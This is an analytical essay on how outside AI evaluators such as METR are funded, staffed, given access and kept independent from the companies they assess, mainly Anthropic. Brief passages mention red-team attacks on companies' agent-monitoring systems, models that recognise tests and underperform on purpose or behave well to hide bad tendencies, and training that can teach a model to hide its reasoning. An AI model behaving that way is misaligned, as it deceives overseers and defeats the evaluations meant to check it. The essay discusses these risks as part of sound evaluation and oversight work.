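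A donor who owns shares in Anthropic has a reason to hope that evaluators treat it gently, and perhaps that they treat OpenAI harshly. But Tallinn and Moskovitz have also spent heavily on preventing AI catastrophes, which gives them a reason to want severe and accurate evaluations of both companies. An outsider can't tell which motive is stronger. A disclosure rule would at least let readers judge for themselves, but Bak-Coleman says that the evaluators' common standard, AEF-1, lets an evaluator's donors hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them.

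### Following one chain of money

Gyges traces a route by which money connected with Anthropic may have reached METR. It has four links:

1. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Moskovitz's part in the 2021 round supports this, although the current size of the stake rests on weak evidence.
2. Good Ventures, through which Moskovitz gives, supplies most of Coefficient's money.
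3. Coefficient funds RAND. Its published grants include $10 million for AI evaluation and testing in September 2025.
4. A RAND programme funded by Coefficient gave METR $10 million. This link rests on Gyges's account, and METR's list of supporters names neither RAND nor Coefficient.

Gyges suspects that Coefficient gave RAND the money on the tacit understanding that it would end up at METR, but admits having no proof. The suspicion is more plausible because the sums are equal and the grant to RAND was for exactly that kind of work, but this doesn't prove that it was the same money. RAND and METR had been partners in Canary since 2024, so RAND had its own reasons to support METR's work.

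Funding could influence evaluators in several ways. Good Ventures can turn down grants that Coefficient recommends, so an evaluator it disliked might lose support without learning why. Coefficient's staff choose the grantees, and many of them know the people they fund. When Coefficient was called Open Philanthropy, it acknowledged in the public summary of its conflict-of-interest policy that many of its team members had close personal ties to organisations that benefit from its grants. RAND could have attached conditions to its grant. METR could also soften a finding, unasked, in the hope of another grant.

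These are all inferences from incentives. No one has shown that anyone in the chain altered an assessment, and an investor who wanted to use METR to protect Anthropic would have had to work through two other institutions. The chain is good evidence that METR isn't financially separate from Anthropic's investors, but weak evidence that those investors affect what METR publishes.

If the $10 million was part of the $71 million, it made up about 14% of the total. Who supplied the rest now matters a great deal, because $71 million is more than four times METR's share of the Audacious award. METR's confidentiality policy sorts information, including about funding, into six levels from public to internally siloed (METR, 2026). Some donors may have good reasons for privacy, but an evaluator that asks the public to trust its donor base has to accept less trust if it keeps part of that base private.

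Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the date and amount of every donation of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, so anyone can see that Epoch depends heavily on one funder. METR appears to have a wider range of donors, but outsiders can't calculate how much it depends on any of them.

### Staff and friendships

Gyges considers personal ties the most serious problem. METR disclosed in one report that some of its staff had "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosted some AI company staff. Gyges praises METR's candour but thinks the disclosure understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw, and Gyges suspects that METR would fail a comparable test.

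Job moves are easier to document. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee left to join METR shortly before September 2026. Bak-Coleman notes that a METR employee credited in the Frontier Risk Report had come from OpenAI, one of the companies the report assessed. Bak-Coleman also notes that the report's AEF-1 checklist, which covers only current jobs, didn't mention this. Other members of the AI Evaluator Forum have similar connections. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight AI Standards previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed Longview's AI programme.

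The most awkward case for METR is its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, because one of the assessors was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks, which is how Bak-Coleman knows about them, but it correctly answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. A reader could reasonably trust that person's contribution less, since someone who hopes to join a company has a reason not to antagonise it. Whether this made the whole assessment significantly less trustworthy depends on how much of it the person did.

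Transluce's rules might not have kept the assessor out either. They automatically exclude people who work for a company or have a significant financial interest in it, but that may not cover someone who is discussing a job there and hasn't yet accepted it. Transluce does require staff to report potential conflicts and can exclude them case by case. A rule against discussing a job with a company while evaluating it would close the gap with little burden.

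AI companies and safety officials defended evaluators' ties to the companies, telling Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit and that people who have worked at frontier AI companies are well suited to evaluating the models. Someone who has never worked near a frontier model may miss the ways a test can mislead. When asking for donations, METR's founder said that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at those companies, and that it competes with them on pay.

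This is a good reason to hire former employees, but a much weaker reason to assign them to evaluate their former employer. METR assesses several companies, so it could often send a former OpenAI researcher to Anthropic. That would still be a conflict under the American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology rules that Bak-Coleman cites, which also cover ties to makers of competing products. Under those rules, a guideline panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. Evaluators could adopt a similar rule, letting former employees explain how the company works but leaving the conclusions to others.

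### Access at the company's discretion

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that embedded evaluators had a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Gyges finds the comparison absurd because bank supervisors work for the government and a bank can't send them away. Gyges argues that Anthropic could take back any power METR has over it, and that METR's staff know this. Gyges adds that METR had about 35 employees, few of whom seemed to evaluate models directly, while Anthropic had thousands.

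Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is presumably using "operationally" in a narrow sense, because every evaluator embedded in a company depends on it for desks, accounts and permission to be there.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its earliest full review of an Anthropic risk report, illustrates this dependence. It reports that METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about its model Claude Opus 4. METR then wanted to question employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check that the two accounts agreed. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and others privately. By the time the review came out, METR had interviewed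 one employee. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model.

Yet the same review changed Anthropic's account of its own model. Anthropic had first told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. During these exchanges, METR's list of objections shrank from 6 significant and 17 minor issues in an earlier version to 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Anthropic had addressed many of the original points, but readers have only METR's word that it didn't drop any as a courtesy to Anthropic.

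Anthropic's rights over publication also seem to have had little effect on METR's conclusions. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of an October 2026 review or removed any passage from it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic removed nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the larger November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR had the right to tell readers so, and did in the opening lines of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

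METR has also criticised Anthropic in public. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI that automates AI research and found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and thought the results provided little information about the overall level of risk. Anthropic did not punish METR for the criticism in this case, and five months later gave it employee-like access.

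METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July had been low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR published the review in November, at an inconvenient time for Anthropic, which sold shares to the public two weeks later.

These examples rebut the claim that METR can't risk disagreeing with Anthropic, but they don't show what would happen in a more serious dispute. In three of its reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk it examined was low or very low, so its criticism concerned arguments and thresholds, not a danger that might force the company to withdraw a product. If METR found that a profitable model was too dangerous to use, it would have to weigh that finding against its access to the next model, and,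 as Bak-Coleman points out, AEF-1 provides no way to remove that pressure.

Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, and METR can't fix that alone. The staffing objection has weakened somewhat since September, because six METR employees now work inside Anthropic. But six people can't follow what thousands are doing, so they must rely heavily on what the company records and what its staff choose to tell them.

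Publishing more evidence would reduce the need to trust evaluators. Cotra (2026), a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field can't develop safety standards if it relies on opaque judgment. She worries that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" has run ahead of the science, since companies don't yet make structured claims about loss of control that anyone could cleanly check. If outsiders could see the evidence, an evaluator's friendships and donors would matter less, because a biased reading would be easier to catch.

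### The political objection

The Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against what it regards as online censorship, is more concerned about the influence of people like METR's staff over everyone else than about Anthropic's influence over METR. The foundation's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes a "partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts" who use ties to government, industry and the media to put themselves in charge of a new technology.

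In its account, the parts reinforce one another. Companies commission evaluations, safety groups publish alarming incidents, philanthropists pay for journalism about the risks, and the resulting fear strengthens the case for giving evaluators more power. The people who define the danger then also judge whether it is present. The argument doesn't depend on corruption, because sincere people may also overrate a danger that makes their own work important, and voters can't remove them if they do.

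Much of the evidence in the article concerns other people. Its fullest example is Aviv Ovadya, who proposed restrictions on Donald Trump's Facebook account in 2021 and later advised an OpenAI programme on public participation in AI rules. Neither activity is dangerous-capability evaluation. The article cites two things against METR itself: political opinions it attributes to the chief executive, including support for open borders, and METR's collaboration with RAND, which gets more than half of its funding from the federal government. The opinions have no evident bearing on whether a model can complete a task, and RAND's federal funding ties it to the government, not to AI companies.

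METR's published findings also fit the theory poorly. An organisation that depended on alarm for funding would have had little reason to report that AI tools slowed programmers down, or to agree repeatedly that Anthropic's models posed little catastrophic risk. However, METR's description of itself starts with the possibility that companies will lose control of AI, and METR asks for money to study that possibility. Readers who doubt the danger may reasonably want other evaluators with different starting assumptions.

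Curi reports that critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism as well as to the companies. Whether or not this criticism is fair, it could affect funding, because a government that shares it could choose other evaluators, however good METR's tests are.

### Do mainstream donors weaken the objection?

METR bases its claim to independence largely on the range of its donors. Pew and Packard strengthen that claim because neither is an AI investor in the way Tallinn and Moskovitz are, and neither belongs to the effective altruism movement. Their support therefore partly answers criticism from both Bak-Coleman and the Foundation for Freedom Online.

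Mainstream foundations probably hold some AI shares, because large endowments usually hold diversified funds, which own stock in companies such as Google's parent and Microsoft. But a foundation with a small fraction of its money in each of thousands of companies has much less reason to care about any one of them than a foundation with most of its money in Anthropic. Transluce draws the same distinction in its rules, which exclude diversified funds from the definition of direct equity.

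How much mainstream donors add to METR's independence depends on how much they give, and most of those amounts are unknown. If Pew gave a small grant and an Anthropic investor gave ten times as much, a varied list of donors wouldn't show which ones METR depends on. Money already promised may protect METR better than a variety of donors does. At the $15 million METR sought for its main work in 2026, the $71 million committed would last nearly five years, although METR is growing and the money may arrive gradually. An evaluator with several years of funding committed can lose a donor without laying off staff.

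Companies pay their own financial auditors, which METR would not allow. But the law limits auditors' personal and financial ties to their clients, and regulators can punish those who break the rules. METR's rules on personal ties are looser. More grants from Pew or Packard would add to METR's financial independence, which is already strong.

Bak-Coleman also writes that medical journals and societies adopted conflict-of-interest rules after a history of industry influence biasing study results. That history is the best reason to take his argument seriously, though it applies only indirectly to METR. A drug company that sponsors a trial of its own product is much more directly connected to the result than an investor whose money reaches an evaluator through two other organisations. In Bak-Coleman's tobacco example, the money did pass through one charity, a foundation, but it came from a tobacco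 company, Philip Morris, rather than from an investor.

Medicine and universities address conflicts of interest by requiring individual researchers to disclose their interests and sometimes to step aside, rather than by relying on a variety of funders. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) requires researchers to avoid or mitigate perceived financial conflicts as well as real ones. MIT also notes that some foundations have chosen to apply the US Public Health Service's rules, which were written for government money, to the research they fund.

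Mainstream foundations could do the same for AI evaluation. As a condition of a grant, they could ask an evaluator to publish how much it receives from each large donor, to list donors' known stakes in AI companies, and to keep people from assessing a company while they are discussing a job there. They could also pay for the evaluator to hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and to publish the results, as Gyges has challenged METR to do.

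## What besides money limits the work?

METR raised about $71 million in the six months to August 2026 and plans to spend it on studies of autonomous capabilities, risk assessments and investigations of AI incidents, among other projects. Funding can pay for staff, computers and tests, but AI companies can still refuse to open their records.

Some of METR's most useful recent work cost very little. In early 2026 one employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported similar discoveries at OpenAI, where one METR employee and one from Redwood Research had also spent three weeks. The two exercises took about nine weeks of staff time, and both required the company's consent.

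### Anthropic's terms

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for embedded evaluators, warned that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and urged the industry to slow down. He committed Anthropic to stronger outside assessment of its models and safety practices. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and talking to other organisations, including Hugging Face.

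The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR employees can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team. Anthropic supplies their hardware and workspace, and it has no veto over the risk analyses they publish. Anthropic still had a veto over a review METR published five days after the announcement, presumably because they had agreed the review's terms earlier.

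Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's November assessment. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so, and whether a finding depended heavily on the missing material. These terms are better for readers than those of the May Frontier Risk Report, under which a company could withdraw without anyone knowing. But they limit redaction less than the AI Evaluator Forum's letter does.

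Anthropic can't veto METR's announcement of an unwelcome conclusion, but it can remove the reasons METR gives, which makes the conclusion easier to dismiss.

### The assessment of November 5

METR set out to estimate how much AI was speeding up AI research and development at Anthropic. If each model helps build the next, dangerous capabilities could arrive sooner than evaluators and governments expect, and people outside the company might learn about them late.

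The work ran from August 12 to October 29, so it began before Amodei made his commitment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed data on training compute (the computing power used to build models), headcount and the company's own use of AI. Anthropic paid METR nothing but supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

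METR also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from inside training and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests but was more open than METR expected. METR did not ask for or get a chance to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. The team added that it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The one-line summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) leaves out these qualifications and puts the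 pace at around twice that of a year earlier.

The main public evidence is a composite score called AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the scores rose in two periods:

acceleration = rate of increase since October 2025 / rate of increase before

The main analysis gave a result of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), meaning that one year at the new rate would bring nearly two years' progress at the old one. The interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score, not for the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

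Because the result is a ratio, an unusually slow period before October 2025 would also make the later acceleration look larger than it was. When METR included models from every developer in the analysis, it got a ratio of 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It was much less sure how much AI had contributed. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI as of October 2026, but thought other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's contribution. One researcher said colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and could now try far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably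 the biggest factor.

In informal polls on Anthropic's internal messaging system, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A programmer who finishes the code for an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for the training run, and the experiment may then fail.

### What readers can check

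Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it didn't want confidential details to help its competitors speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Anthropic's reason is commercially convenient, but it also has some merit as a safety argument, because someone who fears rapid AI progress shouldn't want the methods behind it to spread. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic removed a given passage for safety or for commercial reasons.

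METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". For example, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. That may be the most important claim in the assessment, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

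The AECI result is easier to examine because readers can see how the estimate changes under different assumptions and compare the trend with the models they can use themselves. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. Scores for internal models make that explanation much less plausible, but readers again depend on Anthropic for these, since nobody outside the company can reproduce them. If the faster rate continues, models that Anthropic releases in 2027 should confirm it, a year after the warning.

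METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly where the gaps are.

These gaps matter because Anthropic's own safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets it if capabilities are advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the unredacted version, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

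The public numbers don't show whether Anthropic has reached the threshold of two. The main estimate is 1.9, and plausible alternatives fall on both sides of the threshold. METR's comparison period might also include slower stretches than the "fastest sustained rate" in the policy, which would make the threshold harder to reach than the estimate suggests. To find out, readers have to trust people who have seen the redacted evidence.

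METR's access still gave readers information that Anthropic's public reports left out. In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, its central estimate was a speedup of just below two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

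A larger grant would have made little difference to any of this. If METR had about 20 staff in 2024, it spent roughly $400,000 per person. At that rate, two and a half people for eleven weeks would cost a little over $200,000, or 0.3% of the $71 million. The true cost may have been several times higher, but METR would still have had plenty left. Donors could pay for the same work at every frontier AI company, but each company would still decide what the evaluators saw and what the public could read.

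### Access without evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how outside evaluators' access to AI companies can produce useful results. Access alone is not enough, because an evaluator can spend months inside a company without giving the public anything to examine, and may still rely mostly on what the company says even with access to a model.

METR's check of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its September release shows how the second problem arises. METR (2026) based its preliminary assessment mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR added a small amount of its own testing, for which it had ten business days of access to the model. It then drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit. METR disclosed all this at the start, so readers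 had no reason to mistake the summary for an independent measurement. But less than three weeks after the summary came out, the Forum demanded full editorial control for evaluators in its letter.

Cotra proposes that evaluators publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can. Outsiders would still have to trust that METR wasn't lying, but they could judge difficult scientific questions for themselves. They could also tell which evaluators were competent, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one. Scientists who don't work for AI companies gain less from fast progress, so they might weigh safety against speed differently.

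Companies would also benefit from more detailed reports. Competitors struggle to share detailed information privately for legal and social reasons, so they learn about each other's safety work mostly from published reports. Cotra often talks to company researchers who read these reports to see how others monitor or train their models, but the reports rarely contain enough detail for them to copy the methods.

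Cotra's argument for publication is strongest for safety practices, since OpenAI might monitor its own agents better if Anthropic explained in detail how it monitors its agents. The argument is weakest for the subject of the November assessment, because a detailed explanation of why Anthropic's research had accelerated might help OpenAI accelerate too.

METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, one of its more open reports, included an appendix on methods, but METR did not publish its prompts or code. Cotra says limited capacity and the need to protect companies' intellectual property prevent full openness. Donors could pay for more staff time to prepare evidence for publication, but the companies would still decide what to redact.

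Evaluators' own caution also keeps information from the public. METR tells its staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. Staff may say that one company's model did better than another's on METR's tasks, but outside official communications they should avoid broad claims, such as that no company is close to a certain capability. They should not confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because that would help people work out which models it can access. These rules probably help persuade companies to trust METR with their secrets, but they also prevent some of the best-informed people in the field from speaking freely.

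### Tests that models outgrow

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy offered to fund better capability evaluations because it doubted that existing ones were good enough for the decisions companies and governments wanted to base on them. Its *Request for Proposals*, which closed in April 2025, described three problems. Tests were too easy or too remote from serious harm, researchers didn't understand well what the results meant, and outside evaluators had too little access, and tighter security would reduce that access further.

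To keep tests from becoming too easy, Open Philanthropy asked for tasks that would challenge world-class experts and take them days or longer. Results on existing benchmarks justified this concern. Leading models scored less than 2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, when it came out, but OpenAI's o3 had already reached 25%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten people in two of the five categories it was tested on in LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark.

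Open Philanthropy also wanted tests that could "rule in" a danger, meaning that a high score would be strong evidence that a model could cause serious harm. Cybench tested some of the necessary hacking skills, but not the ability to find serious flaws unknown to a program's developers. About a year after the request closed, Claude Mythos Preview could find such flaws.

METR's November 2026 update of its time-horizon study describes new tasks that take people much longer, but models had outgrown the earlier ones by then. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about what to measure.

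METR could not set an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities from these tests. It judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but this judgement also drew on earlier trends and a little information from Anthropic. When tests can't establish a model's limits, evaluators therefore depend more on the company for evidence, and so on how much access it gives them.

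Anthropic itself has had the same difficulty. Its February 2026 risk report covered Claude Opus 4.6, which had reached the top of most of its tests of autonomy. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Sixteen people are too few to support much confidence. Suppose all 16 had been chosen at random and none thought the model could replace a junior researcher. The largest share p of all employees who might still think so, at the usual 95% level, comes from

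(1 − p)^16 = 0.05

which gives a p of about 17%. Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a "no", which in a survey of 16 is an error of about six percentage points.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it, as did the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. Benzinga (2026), citing Anthropic's next risk report, reported that the company's most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate too by August. By then Anthropic had also become less confident that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research.

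### What a score means

Open Philanthropy's second concern was how to interpret test results. A test measures what a model does under particular conditions, but better instructions, better software or further training can improve its performance later. Open Philanthropy wanted research on how large these gains might be, so that evaluators could estimate what a model might soon do as well as what it does today. Grants can pay for this research, and much of it doesn't require access to a company's secrets.

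Models that recognise tests are a harder problem. They could do badly on purpose to hide an ability, or behave well to hide a bad tendency. METR raised the second possibility in its review of Opus 4.6. Cotra has a related worry about the benchmarks companies use to report how well their models follow human intentions. It is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only taught them to do well on those benchmarks.

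Evaluators can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognizes a test, and Anthropic let METR see that reasoning for Mythos 5.1. Donors can also pay evaluators to build more realistic tests. But the most realistic evidence comes from what a model does in ordinary use, and AI companies hold most of those records.

### Timing people on long tasks

Comparing models with people becomes expensive as tasks get longer. Open Philanthropy wanted tests to compare models with suitable people, often both professionals and novices, who were given proper tools, training and pay. METR's time horizons depend on knowing how long a person needs for each task.

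Suppose, as a rough estimate, that METR times three people on each of 30 tasks that take a working week, and pays them $100 an hour. That would cost 30 × 3 × 40 × $100, or $360,000. If models keep improving at the latest pace, with horizons growing tenfold in a year, tasks at the edge of their ability will cost $3.6 million to time a year later and $36 million a year after that. A well-funded evaluator could afford $3.6 million, but $36 million is half of what METR raised in its best six months.

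There is also a limit that no grant can remove. A task that takes a person three months takes at least three months to time. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, models' horizons would grow by a factor of

2^(3/3.6) ≈ 1.8

while the person worked. By the time METR had its human result, models might have moved well beyond it. If the best models now have a horizon of about a working week, they would reach three working months in a little over a year at this pace.

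METR can ask experts to estimate how long such tasks would take, as it already does for some, but estimates make the results less reliable. It could also divide a long project into parts and time each one, but that would miss some of what makes a long project difficult, including deciding what the parts should be. Open Philanthropy specifically wanted high scores to require that skill.

### Hiring

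METR competes for staff with the companies it evaluates. The best-paid person in its 2024 tax filing earned about $244,000, and a charity can't offer shares that might become valuable when a company goes public. Donors can narrow the salary gap. An extra $100,000 a year for each of the 32 technical and operations staff listed on METR's website would cost $3.2 million, less than 5% of its recent commitments.

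The work is limited by the number of people with the right experience, which higher pay wouldn't increase. Evaluators have to understand leading models well enough to know how a test can mislead. Anthropic lists both this expertise and independence from the company among its requirements. Many people with the expertise gained it at AI companies, so an evaluator that hires more of them has more conflicts of interest to manage.

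METR can't freely move people from a quiet project to a busy one either. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its answers, and they refer to it by an animal codename, even among colleagues who know which model it is. New employees go through background checks and individual training, in which a colleague asks them sensitive questions to see how they respond. METR has good reasons for these precautions, but they also slow its growth.

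### Security

METR had two security incidents in 2026. Someone stole a key in March, and in May attackers tried to reach METR's internal data through an entry point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes it lost nothing sensitive in either incident.

A month before the theft, METR published a description of its defences. They included physical login keys, a list of approved software, central monitoring, security tests at least once a year and continuing advice from outside experts. METR also had a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means an auditor had examined the design of its controls at a particular date. These measures probably limited the damage, but they did not prevent either incident.

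The stolen key gave access only to models that anyone could pay to use. If it had given access to an unreleased model, the company that made it might reasonably have stopped sharing such models with METR, and other companies might have followed. Evaluators also have to contain the systems they test. After an initial scan, METR had no evidence that AI agents had hacked anyone else during its evaluations.

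Money helps more with security than with most of these problems, but much of its cost is about the same for a small organisation as for a large one. If companies demand this level of protection from everyone, small university groups and new charities may be unable to provide it, leaving a few large evaluators with most of the access. A funder that wants more variety could pay for secure computers and staff that several small evaluators share.

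Embedding evaluators also reduces some of the risk, because people who work on Anthropic's hardware have less need to take its confidential information elsewhere. But it also makes them dependent on Anthropic's systems.

### Help from inside the companies

An evaluator with access to a company's data still needs employees to explain what the data mean and what else to ask for. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR had interviewed one employee by the time of publication. A year later it interviewed about 15. Some of what they told it, such as which experiments researchers used to skip, would be hard to find in a database.

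The Associated Press reported that in October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information, and said the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this account. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which Korbak considered part of the job.

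Whichever account is right, OpenAI's remaining employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators. Donors could pay for legal advice for employees unsure what they may disclose, but only the company can give them permission. It could do so at almost no cost by stating in writing which subjects its staff may discuss with METR and who can approve discussion of others.

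## Who will pay for evaluation on a larger scale?

METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic was cheap, but it was one evaluator visiting one company once. GovAI's researchers want detailed reports at least every quarter, and the AI Evaluator Forum wants each company to host several evaluators. Suppose six companies each host three evaluators, and each evaluator produces four assessments a year at $1 million apiece, about five times the rough estimate for METR's work at Anthropic. The yearly bill would be

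6 × 3 × 4 × $1 million = $72 million

METR raised commitments of about $72 million in six months of 2026, but that money also has to pay for its research and may have to last for years. Donors, AI companies, an industry levy or governments could each cover $72 million a year. The bigger differences between them are in how dependable their funding is and how they could retaliate against an evaluator that reported unfavorable findings.

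### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Its staff will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess whether they behave as intended, and test the safeguards against misuse. Each firm expects to spend $1 billion or more over five years on "building capacity" for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

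Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) adds the two sums together. Canary's $38 million is about 2% of that total. Spread evenly over five years, the $2 billion is $400 million a year, roughly the total of Coefficient Giving's published grants for all AI safety work in 2025.

These are expectations, and only half of the money would come from Anthropic. Accenture presumably hopes to sell evaluations to other AI companies, so its billion is partly a bet on a new market. "Capacity" could also include training and software. Still, even if only a fifth of the money paid for assessments, that would be $80 million a year, enough to cover the cost estimated above.

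Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation directly. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic says the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet. Anthropic may well mean this, but it also benefits from paying directly because it can choose its evaluator.

Stanciuc notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Accenture would therefore struggle to meet a condition that the AI Evaluator Forum set in its open letter, published on the day of the announcement: embedded evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with the company they evaluate.

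Accenture also helps businesses and governments put AI to use, so it could lose consulting work if it found Claude unsafe. Anthropic presents this experience as an advantage, because Accenture knows how organisations use AI in practice. Accenture has a reason to be strict, because it earns most of its money from other clients and would damage its reputation with them if it approved a model that then did serious harm.

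### What payment does to an evaluator

Evaluators broadly agree that a fee should never depend on the result. But a fixed fee can still create pressure if the company decides whether to renew the contract. The expected cost of a harsh finding is roughly

d × F × n

where d is how much the finding raises the chance of losing the contract, F is the yearly fee and n is the number of years the contract would otherwise have run. If a harsh report adds ten percentage points to the risk of losing a $20 million contract with four years to go, it costs the evaluator $8 million on average. The company doesn't have to threaten anyone for the evaluator to notice this.

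METR takes no fees from the companies it evaluates. If a company withdraws access to its models and records, which matters a great deal to METR's work, METR can still pay its staff. An evaluator that depends on fees can lose its access and its income at the same time.

Contracts can reduce the financial risk to an evaluator of publishing a harsh report. If Anthropic had to pay for five years whatever the evaluator found, the evaluator would risk no money until the contract ended. The Forum asks for this kind of security in its letter. Transluce, which may accept payment from developers, promises to disclose when a developer has paid for an evaluation and to require the developer to do the same, including when the developer uses the evaluation to satisfy a regulator. Disclosure would make a biased report easier to discount, but it wouldn't remove the pressure that caused the bias.

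Having AI companies pay for evaluation has a large advantage, because it puts the cost on the businesses that create the risk and lets the budget grow with the industry. A donor might reasonably ask why charity should pay to inspect the products of a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

### New AI fortunes

Philanthropic spending on evaluation looks small next to the Accenture figures, but it could grow quickly. In a September 2026 interview with the news site Semafor, Alexander Berger projected $40 billion a year in new American giving and put that at four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan points out that the projection comes from a model and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Less than 0.2% of the $40 billion would cover $72 million of assessments.

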